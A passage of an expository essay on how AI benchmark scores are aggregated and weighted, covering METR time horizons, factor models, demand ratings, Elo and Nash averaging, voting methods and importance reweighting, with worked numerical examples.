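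They also plotted the systems' IRT abilities without converting them into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (where 1 is a perfect match). Their own improved horizons matched METR's less closely. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of relative ability on this suite, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the growth in the chart doesn't come from the method. But difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for items that take people weeks, and a straight line fitted to shorter items would not reveal a change.

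A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the suite. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The measure barely works in domains where human time and AI success are only weakly related. METR found little correlation between them in understanding videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid work. If systems are about as likely to pass a five-minute item as a five-hour one, a small improvement could multiply the horizon many times.

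Even within software, METR's items are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no system had passed 30% on the messier half of the items at the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style horizons were extrapolated from a different index, so the ratios reflect both the difference between the two kinds of work and any error in the conversion. They are still a strong reason not to read a horizon as the length of job one can hand over to an AI.

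METR's latest results come from a suite with much longer items and some that are hard to mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public systems had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new items with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same coding and optimisation items.

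Systems were also improving at work that calls for judgment, but were weaker at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon for all this work would need relative weights for designing evaluations and repairing code, and the time each takes a person doesn't determine those weights.

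### Factor models

With scores from many benchmarks but no results for single items, researchers can look for a few abilities that explain why the scores rise and fall together. In a factor model with one factor:

score on a benchmark = loading × general factor + whatever is specific to that benchmark + error

The scores are standardised so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loading measures how strongly a benchmark is related to the factor. Additional factors can represent narrower abilities such as mathematics. Combining many benchmarks reduces the influence of leaked answers or faulty items in any one of them, but the result still depends on which benchmarks are included.

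An example shows how large that influence can be. Suppose the scores on any two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.8, as do those on any two language benchmarks, while mathematics and language correlate at 0.4. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between systems. It gives these results for two collections:

| Collection | Language's share of the weights | Correlation of a language benchmark with the general score | Correlation of a mathematics benchmark with the general score |
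|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mathematics, 2 language | 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 6 mathematics, 2 language | 18% | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Language makes up a quarter of the larger collection but gets only 18% of the weight, because the method favours whatever most of the benchmarks have in common. Suppose system P is one standard deviation above average in mathematics and average in language, while Q is 0.2 standard deviations above average in mathematics and one above in language. Q leads by 0.6 to 0.5 in the smaller collection, but P leads by 0.82 to 0.34 in the larger one. Removing four mathematics benchmarks from the larger collection would put Q back in front.

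The same thing happens with real systems. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses IRT but treats each benchmark roughly as a single item with its own difficulty. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores on the full index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164, while GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics. An index with more software benchmarks could therefore have had a different leader.

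Trends can also depend on the collection. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but there were too few early results to rule it out. A high position on the index doesn't guarantee success at a particular job either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six systems on work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

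Differences in size among language models can distort the results of a factor model, just as age distorted the correlation between planning and vocabulary in the previous section. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the results will show a strong general ability even if the scores are unrelated among models of the same size.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Othniel Kearns's Oxford thesis, which came out as a paper in February 2026, argues that this has happened in earlier studies. It compares two established methods with a new one:

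| Method | What explains the scores | Kearns's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factor model | Hidden abilities, plus measurement error | Ignores size, so the main factor often stands in for size |
| Observational scaling law | Principal components of the scores, used to predict performance on other benchmarks | Ignores measurement error, so the components fit the particular benchmarks too closely |
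| Structured capabilities model | Size affects hidden abilities, which affect scores, plus measurement error | |

Kearns fitted all three to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult language problems. The structured model fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model, by measures that penalise complexity, and no longer had one dominant factor that seemed to stand in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did. The prediction result matters more here, because an ability that helps to predict results on new benchmarks is less tied to the original collection.

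Kearns's model separates size from ability, but a larger system can still have more of an ability because it is larger. The separation keeps the model from treating everything that improves with size as a single ability. The model is harder to apply to the leading closed systems, whose developers don't publish their sizes, and systems of equal size now differ greatly in training and in how long they reason before answering. The set of abilities still comes from the benchmarks, so if none of them involves working with other people, no factor for that can appear.

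### Rating what each item demands

IRT and factor models infer difficulty or ability from the pattern of results. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) starts from the content of the items instead. Lexin Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, introduced it in 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A language model reads each item and rates it on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, using scales that start at 0. Rubrics describe each level and give examples. An item might require level 4 reasoning, level 1 social understanding and no spatial ability.

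Evaluators then look at how often a system succeeds at each level of a demand. The ability is the level at which success falls to 50%. In this invented example, the same system takes two sets of planning items:

| Demand level | System's success rate | Share of set A | Share of set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 30% |
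| 5 | 15% | 0% | 40% |

The system averages 83% on set A and 41% on set B, but its planning ability is about 3.7 on both. Repeating this estimate for every demand gives a profile, which can show that two systems with the same average have different strengths.

The main complication is that difficult items often make several heavy demands at once. If all the level-5 planning items also required level-5 knowledge, evaluators couldn't tell from a failure which of the two was missing. They can reduce this problem by using items where planning is the largest demand, as long as the benchmarks contain enough of them. The mix of items therefore still matters, but the combination of demands matters more than the number of items at each level.

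Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to about 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models. A program given only an item's demand ratings predicted with about 88% accuracy whether systems such as GPT-4o would succeed. That accuracy should be compared with a baseline, since always predicting success for a system that solves 75% of the items is right 75% of the time. More convincingly, the demand ratings gave better predictions than methods based on the full text of the items, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were not in the program's training data. A plain average over the old items would give the same prediction for every new item.

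In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues extended the approach to jobs in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They chose 18 abilities that most adults share, in four groups: memory, control of attention and behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and communication. Each ability has levels from 0 to 5. They first checked that the method could recover the profiles of simulated systems whose abilities they had set, then profiled six real systems. The real systems' levels varied more between abilities than between model families.

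They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was for their work. They did this because rating real workplace items with the rubrics would have required large collections of such items, which mostly don't exist, or a huge amount of the employees' time. Asking employees about their work is sensible because they know it much better than they can predict what an AI system will do. Their answers can also be reused when a new system appears.

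Employees in different fields gave rather similar answers, and Prunty and colleagues describe a core of abilities shared across workplace activities. But if the weights are similar across jobs, suitability scores will tend to rank the systems similarly for every job, even when the jobs differ in ways the 18 abilities leave out, such as specialist knowledge.

Weights also can't replace minimum requirements. Suppose a job gives language a weight of 50%, planning 30% and memory 20%. Using a weighted average, a system with levels of 5, 4 and 1 scores 3.9, and a system with 3.5 in everything scores 3.5. If the job requires a memory level of at least 3, only the second system can do it, despite its lower score. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system reaches such a threshold, and they recommend using the scores to decide where to run a pilot, not to replace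 one.

Unlike difficulties in IRT, demand ratings don't need a reference population of test-takers, but Prunty and colleagues still set the levels using an intuitive idea of how many people could meet each one, from most adults at level 1 to a small minority at level 5. A one-level step may therefore be larger for one ability than for another, and larger for a machine than for a person. The ratings also depend on the language model that applies the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues argue that rating an item's demands differs from solving it, and cite evidence that such ratings agree well with those of human experts. This agreement supports the reliability of the ratings, but if the rubrics leave out something that makes items hard for AI systems, human experts following the same rubrics will miss it too.

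## Comparing agents across environments

ADeLe rates an item's demands from its content, but the rules of chess aren't enough to tell how hard the next game will be, because that depends on the opponent. The difficulty of auctions, negotiations and joint programming projects also depends on the other participants, who are called co-players here, whether they are partners or rivals.

### Co-players as part of the item

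Hernández-Orallo has a rule for such cases: enlarge M to include every possible combination of environment and co-players, and update p to match. An item is then not "chess" but "chess against this opponent", and the average-case formula applies as before. The new weight is a product:

p(environment, co-players) = p(environment) × q(co-players, given the environment)

If a bargaining game has 40% of the weight and a tenth of the partners in it are stubborn, then bargaining with a stubborn partner has a weight of 4%. q depends on the environment because chess opponents and bargaining partners come from different groups, and because games have different numbers of players. With 20 agents, each agent has 19 possible opponents in a two-player game. In a seven-player game such as Diplomacy, each has 27,132 possible groups of six co-players, without counting the different ways to assign countries.

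Evaluators usually think about p(environment), since they have to pick the games. They often leave q to whoever happens to enter.

### Three Go programs that beat one another in a cycle

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives results for three Go programs that show how much q can matter. Two are versions of AlphaGo. V uses a value network, which estimates who is winning, and P uses a policy network, which proposes moves. The third, Zen, is an older program. V beat P in 70% of their games, P beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat V in 60%.

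The table shows each program's average win rate under different choices of q. A program's game against a copy of itself counts as 50%, so that all three programs face the same opponents.

| Opponents | V | P | Zen | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 53% | 60% | 37% | P |
| Only P | 70% | 50% | 0% | V |
| Only V | 50% | 30% | 60% | Zen |
| 70% V, 10% P, 20% Zen | 50% | 46% | 52% | Zen |
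| Equilibrium weights | 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |

Any of the three can come first. Even when all entrants are weighted equally, as in a league, the result depends on who enters. If P's developer entered two more copies of P, V would lead by 60% to 56%, because V is good at beating P.

A fixed panel of opponents makes results from different years comparable, but developers can specialise in beating it. Hernández-Orallo suggests keeping past participants in later competitions to link the years, but warns that systems may then specialise in beating old, bad players. He would prefer to generate opponents, perhaps giving them extra information or resources to make up for their weak play. Stronger opponents can also separate agents better. In one of his experiments, 2,000 policies each played against 50 teams of opponents. In a second round with only the eight best agents, average rewards were lower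 and the results were more spread out.

An evaluator who knows how often a system will meet each co-player can use those proportions as weights, as in the fourth row, just as a firm can take its item weights from its own records. The co-player weights go out of date whenever the other participants change their software.

The last row uses the weights of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Here the players are two people who each choose a mix of the three programs to play for them. The only mix that no other mix beats on average is 62.5% V, 12.5% P and 25% Zen. In a cycle of three, each program's share is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two. Against this mix, all three programs win half their games. These equal scores are a fair description of a cycle, but they are little help in choosing an opponent for an exhibition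 match.

### What Elo ratings leave out

Most game leagues summarise results with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. The predicted chance of winning is:

P(win) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

This is the same logistic curve as in Rasch's model, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. A player rated 100 points above the opponent has a 64% chance of winning. After each game, points move from the loser to the winner in proportion to how surprising the result was.

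Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings stop changing when every player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The ratings therefore reflect how many games each player won against the opponents it met, but not which opponents it beat. Elo ratings fitted to the Go results favoured the wrong player in two of the three matches. They predicted that P would beat V in 59% of games, but P won 30%, and that V would beat Zen in 58%, but V won 40%.

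Elo can predict every win rate exactly only if the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A has to beat C at 6 to 1. Results can break this rule without forming a cycle. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the league, Elo gives A only about a 63% chance of beating C.

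Adding copies of an agent can also create a ranking where there is none. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, all three have equal ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues report that adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating by 63 points and raises B's by 63. (Under their own condition for stable ratings, each change would be about 72 points.) With a 126-point gap, B should beat A about two thirds of the time, but A still wins 90% of their games.

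Balduzzi and colleagues also devised a multidimensional version of Elo that gives each player two extra numbers to represent cycles. Its predictions had the right favourite in all three Go matches. But the extra numbers do not rank the players, and Lanctot and colleagues note that copies can still distort these ratings. A single rating is a reasonable summary if there are few cycles. The league can check for cycles by comparing predicted and actual results for each pair of players.

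### Unfamiliar partners and open arenas

Agents that train only with copies of themselves can develop private conventions. If one group learns to pass oncoming agents on the left and another on the right, agents pass safely within their own group but collide with agents from the other. A test in which agents play only with their training partners would not reveal this.

Melting Pot, a test suite that Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, deliberately puts unfamiliar co-players into M. Each of its more than 80 scenarios combines a game world with a background population of agents that the tested agents did not meet in training. The researchers trained these background agents with reinforcement learning, which saved much of the work of designing them by hand. In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority and receive visitors, while in others they are the visitors.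 Only the tested agents' rewards count towards the score. The tests exposed weaknesses in standard training methods that training scores had not shown.

The background populations determine q, so a good score is evidence of how well an agent does with unfamiliar agents like those in the populations, and much weaker evidence of how well it does with human partners. A plain average over scenarios also gives more weight to game worlds that have more background populations.

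Visitors have even more influence in open arenas such as Chatbot Arena, a public league for language models, where people enter a prompt, compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game with three players, the two models and the prompt, whereas Elo treats it as a game between the two models. As with models X and Y, the mix of prompts can decide which model ranks higher, and the visitors who determine that mix may not be typical users. Anyone can also skew the mix by submitting many similar prompts that favour one model.

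### Environments with unlike scores

Evaluators can compare agents that never interact by their results in the same set of environments, but those results are often on very different scales. In a set of 54 games for the Atari 2600, an old games console, most scores are positive, but scores in Skiing are below −10,000. Evaluators usually divide each score by some reference result before averaging, and the reference determines how much a point in each game affects the average.

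In this invented example, agent J scores 600 at pinball and 40 in a maze, and agent K scores 400 and 90. J leads by 200 pinball points and K by 50 maze points, so K has the higher average if a maze point counts for more than four pinball points.

| Divide by | Pinball divisor | Maze divisor | Pinball points per maze point | J's average | K's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 320 | 245 |
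| Random player's result | 100 | 2 | 50 | 13.0 | 24.5 |
| Human result | 200 | 100 | 2 | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Best known result | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

J leads on raw scores and when the reference is human, and K leads in the other two cases. Atari researchers often subtract the random player's score from both the agent's and the human's before dividing the agent's by the human's. With that method, the divisors here would be 100 and 98, and J would lead. Subtracting the same amount from J's and K's scores doesn't affect their order, so only the change in divisors could.

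Human results make the scores easy to understand, but they depend on who played and for how long. If people barely do better than random play in a game, its divisor is tiny, and one agent's huge score there can dominate the average. Random results are even worse divisors because they can be close to zero or negative. Dividing by the best result keeps positive scores between 0 and 1, but a new agent can then change the order of two others whose own results have stayed the same. For example, if a new agent scored 300 in the maze, a maze point would be worth only 3.3 pinball points and J would overtake K.

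AgentBench, a set of eight kinds of tasks for language-model agents, divides each model's score on a task by the average score of all models on that task. A point on a task with an average of 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a point on a task with an average of 50. This stops easy tasks from dominating the overall score, but it gives the most weight per point to tasks that nearly every model fails, so a few lucky successes on those tasks affect the overall score most.

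### When an environment appears twice

Even with a common scale, the ranking can depend on which environments are included. Suppose agent A scores 1.0 in one environment and 0.4 in another, while B scores 0.6 and 0.7. A has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.65. If the designer adds a copy of the second environment, A's average falls to 0.60 and B's rises to 0.67, which puts B ahead.

Near-copies of a task are easy to miss, and they can change how agents rank. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a fourth task, a minor variant of the third, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order.

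Designers can prevent this by grouping similar items and weighting the groups. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of agents that handle digital ownership tokens. Some of its tasks are synthetic, and others use the code of real contracts. The designers considered both kinds equally important, so they gave them equal weight in two of the three categories of request. Counting every task equally would have given the real contracts 62% of the weight in one of these categories and 70% in the other. The designers also reported scores under two other weightings, so readers can check whether the choice of weights affects the results. This is a good solution where the groups are obvious, but they often aren't in a collection of hundreds of environments from many designers.

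### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to find redundant environments automatically, so that evaluators could include every environment they had. Their method, Nash averaging, derives the weights from an imaginary game.

To compare agents across environments, the method sets up a game in which each of two players chooses a mix of agents and a mix of environments. A player's payoff is the average score of its agents on the opponent's environments, minus the average score of the opponent's agents on the player's environments. Each player therefore wants strong agents and hard environments. The equilibrium gives a weight to every environment, and an agent's rating is its average score under those weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weights most evenly.

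In the example, let w be the weight of the second environment:

- A's average = 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.4w = 1 − 0.6w
- B's average = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.7w = 0.6 + 0.1w

At w = 0.5, A leads with 0.70. Whoever chooses the environments wants the leading agent's score to be low, and can lower A's by increasing w. This works until w = 4/7, where both agents average 0.657. Beyond that point B leads, and B's score rises with w. The equilibrium weights are therefore 3/7 and 4/7, and A and B tie. (On the other side, the best mix of agents is one seventh A and six sevenths B, which averages 0.657 in both environments.)

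If someone copies the second environment, the two copies split its weight, getting 2/7 each, and both ratings stay at 0.657. The ratings would be the same with any number of copies. The version for agents that play one another works similarly, with the log-odds of winning as the payoff. In a pure cycle, it rates all agents equally, no matter how many copies of one agent enter.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, after scaling the scores in each game to run from 0 to 1. One of the agents was a human player, who tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had probably not surpassed people yet, and that the collection had too many games that suited programs.

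The tie is weak evidence for this, because all agents with a positive share in the equilibrium tie for first place by construction, as A and B did. The result does show that there is a weighting of the games under which no program beat the human, which could not be seen from the plain average. No such weighting was possible after 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human result in all 57 games of a slightly larger set.

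### Objections to Nash averaging

Lanctot and colleagues repeated the Atari calculation with eight programs and found that only four of the 54 games had any weight: Assault (0.36), Boxing (0.29), Breakout (0.26) and Venture (0.09). Four programs tied for first. When they added a human and a random player, four games again had all the weight, but Breakout was the only one of the original four among them. The weight of Montezuma's Revenge rose from 0 to 0.40.

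The small number of games results from the kind of equilibrium used rather than from these particular data. Unless there are exact ties or copies, such an equilibrium gives weight to as many environments as there are agents sharing first place. With eight agents, at most eight environments can receive weight, even if the evaluator runs a thousand.

Nash averaging can give misleading results, as it did on AgentBench. GPT-4 came first on seven of the eight tasks, but the method gave 86.5% of the weight to the other one, web shopping, and GPT-4 tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. This weighting is useful for finding the leading model's weak spot, but the resulting score is a poor summary of performance across all eight tasks.

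Small changes in the data can also cause large jumps in the ratings. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents start out equal. As soon as one becomes slightly stronger, all the weight moves to it, and another's rating falls from the equivalent of a 50% chance of winning to about 18%. Since measured results always contain some noise, evaluators would need to repeat the calculation on resampled data to see how stable the ratings are.

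Nash averaging doesn't remove the need to normalise scores, either. With raw Atari scores, Skiing would get all the weight because its scores are so negative. Scale also matters when scores are positive. If all scores in the second environment of the A and B example, where B is better, were three times as large, the weight would move entirely to the first environment, where scores would now be lower. That would put A in first place, by 1.0 to 0.6.

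A designer might also repeat an environment deliberately, for example by including three warehouses and one office because three quarters of a robot's work will be in warehouses. If the warehouses are effectively the same, Nash averaging treats them as one and ignores how much of the work happens there. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights. I would therefore use it to check a benchmark's chosen weights, not to replace them.

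### Environments as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each environment as a voter that ranks the agents. Only the agents' order within each environment matters, so evaluators don't have to convert pinball scores and maze scores to a common scale. They can also give some environments more votes than others.

The many ways to count the votes have different properties. An agent that beats each rival in more environments than it loses to that rival is a Condorcet winner, and some methods always rank such an agent first. Some methods keep the same winner when copies of an agent are added. With some methods, an agent that wins on two separate sets of environments also wins on the combined set.

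| Method | How it counts | Condorcet winner comes first | Resists copied agents | Shared winner survives merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | no | no | yes |
| Borda | Points for each place | no | no | yes |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten head to head | yes | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts the clearest head-to-head wins first and skips any that would complete a cycle | yes | yes | no |
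| Maximal lotteries | Gives each agent a probability, so that no other mix of agents would beat this one on average | yes | yes | yes |

No method that always names a definite winner can have both the first and the last property. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict because they can pick the winner at random. If the rankings of three agents in three environments are ABC, BCA and CAB, each agent beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the lottery gives each a probability of one third. The lottery is the equilibrium of a game, as in Nash averaging, but the payoffs are vote margins instead of scores.

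On the Atari data, Lanctot and colleagues tried nine voting methods on the same eight programs. All nine methods put Rainbow first. Only A3C changed position relative to the others, ranging from second to fifth place. Adding the human and the random player hardly affected the order of the original eight. On AgentBench, GPT-4 came first under every method. These results are much more stable than those of Nash averaging, though one would expect this stability when a single agent wins most environments.

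They also tested predictions on 31,049 games of Diplomacy between people. Copeland's method predicted the order of finish in new games better than Elo did, and so did a simple form of voting that counts how often a player finishes in the top two or three. Borda did worse than Elo. The comparison did not include maximal lotteries, which would need a table of margins with about 2.8 billion entries (the paper says million) for the 52,958 players.

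The main drawback of voting is that the size of a lead doesn't count. An agent that wins two environments by 0.01 and loses a third by 0.9 beats its rival by two votes to one. If the third environment is a safety test, few people would want that agent ranked first.

Voting also doesn't solve the problem of copied environments. If the first environment votes for A and the second for B, the agents tie, but B wins by two to one after someone copies the second environment. The resistance to copies listed in the table applies only to copied agents. Lanctot and colleagues deliberately accept the effect of copied environments, because a method that ignored repeated tasks could not express that some tasks matter more. An evaluator can give each version of a copied environment half a vote, but only after finding the copy.

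### Newer ratings that resist copies

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) includes a test of how copied agents affect ranking algorithms. The test adds eight copies to eight original agents and measures errors in the ranking of the originals. Each copy ranks directly above or below its original on every task. Real variants of a model are harder to handle because another model will sometimes rank between them.

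Marris and colleagues extended resistance to copies to games with any number of players, including games where players can gain together. Their deviation ratings use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a traffic light can illustrate. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and both get −10 if they crash. If a light lets each driver go half the time, each averages 0.5. A driver who ignored the light while the other obeyed it would average 0 by always stopping, a loss of 0.5, or −4.5 by always going, a loss of 5. Obeying the light is an equilibrium because neither driver gains by ignoring it.

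The rating of a strategy is this change in payoff, so always stopping has a rating of −0.5 and always going has a rating of −5. If there are many equilibria, the method selects one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes that rating, and repeats the process for the remaining strategies. If a strategy is copied, the copy gets the same rating as the original and the other ratings don't change.

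This makes it possible to rate models and prompts together in an arena, but someone still has to choose an objective for the prompt "player". Marris and colleagues mention favouring difficult prompts or favouring prompts that separate the models, and these objectives could produce different ratings. They support the method mainly by proving that it has certain properties, since they know of no general measure of rating quality. The proofs show that the ratings are resistant to copies, but not that a highly rated model will be more useful.

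Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that guarantees for exact copies can fail when a copy differs slightly from the original. In their approach, the evaluator defines a distance between tasks, and a formula makes nearby tasks share weight. Every task keeps some weight, very similar tasks get similar weights, and adding a near-copy hardly changes the weights of distant tasks. They prove that such formulas exist when tasks are points in ordinary geometric space.

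In the A and B example, two distant environments each start with half the weight. Adding a near-copy of the second would split its half between the two copies, making the weights about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

| Method | Two environments | After copying the second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | A leads, 0.70 to 0.65 | B leads, 0.67 to 0.60 |
| Nash averaging | Tie at 0.657 | Tie at 0.657 |
| One vote per environment | Tie, 1 to 1 | B wins, 2 to 1 |
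| Distance-based weights | A leads, 0.70 to 0.65 | A leads, about 0.70 to 0.65 |

Distance-based weights best suit a designer who added the copy by accident, but they can't satisfy every reasonable requirement. Suppose three similar tasks share half the weight, and two of them are much closer to each other than to the third. Treating the close pair as one task would give the third task 1/4 and the others 1/8 each. But if all three are almost identical, it seems unfair for one to count twice as much as another. Berriaud and Wattenhofer chose fairness between near-copies and dropped the requirement that a close pair always count as one task.

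The evaluator also has to choose the distance, and different choices can give very different weights. Two mazes may look almost the same even though only one requires memory, so a distance based on appearance would wrongly make them share weight. A distance based on agents' results would separate them, but only if some of the tested agents differ in memory, and it could change whenever a new agent is added.

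## Reweighting scores and renewing items

A benchmark's weights can stop suiting its users even if the benchmark stays the same. Suppose a firm tested model X on 80 routine and 20 hard items because 80% of its cases were routine, but now half are hard. If the firm kept the result for each item, it can reweight the results to estimate the model's average score on the new mix without rerunning the test.

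### Moving a score to a new distribution

The method is importance weighting, which multiplies each result by the same kind of weight as importance sampling does:

weight = item's probability under the target distribution ÷ its probability under the tested distribution

| Kind of item | Items | Tested share | Target share | Weight | Items X passes | Weighted passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
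| Routine | 80 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 76 | 47.5 |
| Hard | 20 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |

The weighted passes add up to 57.5 out of 100, which is model X's average on an equal mix. Model Y leads on that mix with 67.5%.

The new estimates are less precise, because 20 results now determine half of each score. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

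Here the effective sample size is 100² ÷ (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64, so the 100 results carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. With 95 routine items and 5 hard ones, it would be 19. The formula assumes that results vary equally on both kinds of item. X's results vary more on the hard items, which have the larger weight, so its standard error rises from 2.6 to 4.6 points. X's 100 results therefore give about as precise a score as 48 results from a test with equal numbers of each kind.

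Reweighting can't show how a model performs on kinds of item that nobody tested. If a fifth of the firm's cases are negotiations with suppliers and the test had none, their weight would be 20% divided by zero. If the model averages 70% on the other four fifths, its overall average could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, and only testing it on some negotiations can narrow that range.

Importance weighting also assumes that the success rate within each kind stays the same and only the mix changes. If the test's hard items involve long calculations but the firm's hard cases involve customers who leave out information, X might solve only 5% of the firm's hard cases. Its real average would then be 50%, not 57.5%.

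In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when this assumption fails. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music service will cancel, and they estimated its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on new data by reweighting old results. When they added more inactive customers, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 when they assumed that nothing had changed. They then simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for half of the customers. The data again appeared to contain more inactive customers, but many of them were actually active and unlikely to cancel. Reweighting was now off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

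Benchmark items can also share a label in this misleading way. Sorting items into narrower kinds makes the assumption safer but leaves fewer items in each kind. The firm can also check the assumption by running some of its own cases. Thirty hard cases would usually be enough to tell a 5% success rate from a 20% one.

### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, sort items by difficulty alone. They place every item on a scale from 0 (the easiest in the benchmark) to 1 (the hardest), so that a benchmark becomes a distribution over that scale. They then prove a limit on how far one model's lead over another can differ between the benchmark and a target:

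change in the lead ≤ L × mismatch

The mismatch is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the benchmark's weight must move along the scale to match the target. L is the maximum rate at which the lead changes with difficulty.

Suppose routine items have a difficulty of 0.25 and hard ones 0.75. Reducing the share of routine items from 80% to 50% moves 30% of the weight by 0.5, a mismatch of 0.15. Model Y is 0.10 behind X on routine items and 0.30 ahead on hard ones. If its lead changes evenly in between, L is 0.40 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The lead can therefore change by at most 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, and Y's lead changes by that amount, from −0.02 to 0.10. Because the change can't exceed L × mismatch, a model whose lead on the benchmark is larger than that is also ahead on the target.

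This result is in some tension with how Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty. They use Rasch's version of item response theory, in which the more able model does better at every difficulty. If that were exactly true, a mismatch could change the apparent size of a lead but never reverse it. Reversals require pairs like X and Y, which do not fit on one scale. Sun and colleagues also tried versions with two or three abilities, but most of these did not give stable estimates, perhaps only because results from a dozen models are too few to reveal a second ability.

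A second theorem is about tracking a model's progress during training. If a benchmark has no items between difficulties 0.5 and 0.7, a model could go from failing to solving everything between 0.55 and 0.65 without any change in its score. Sun and colleagues prove that no statistical test can guarantee better than random guessing at detecting an improvement that covers a stretch of the scale no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, however often evaluators rerun the items. A wider stretch must contain at least one item, so enough reruns of each item will reveal the improvement. The impossibility result describes the worst case, in which the improvement doesn't extend beyond the gap. A model that learns to solve items of difficulty 0.6 will probably also get better at items of 0.5 and 0.7.

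### The case for a uniform target

When no target is stated, Sun and colleagues compare each benchmark with a uniform distribution over difficulty. Suppose one model leads another by 20 points on half of the scale and ties it on the other half, but nobody knows which half. Uniform weights give a lead of 10 points either way. Weights of 80% on the easier half and 20% on the harder half give 16 points if the lead is on the easier half and 4 if it is on the harder half. Sun and colleagues prove that only the uniform distribution guarantees the average lead in the worst case.

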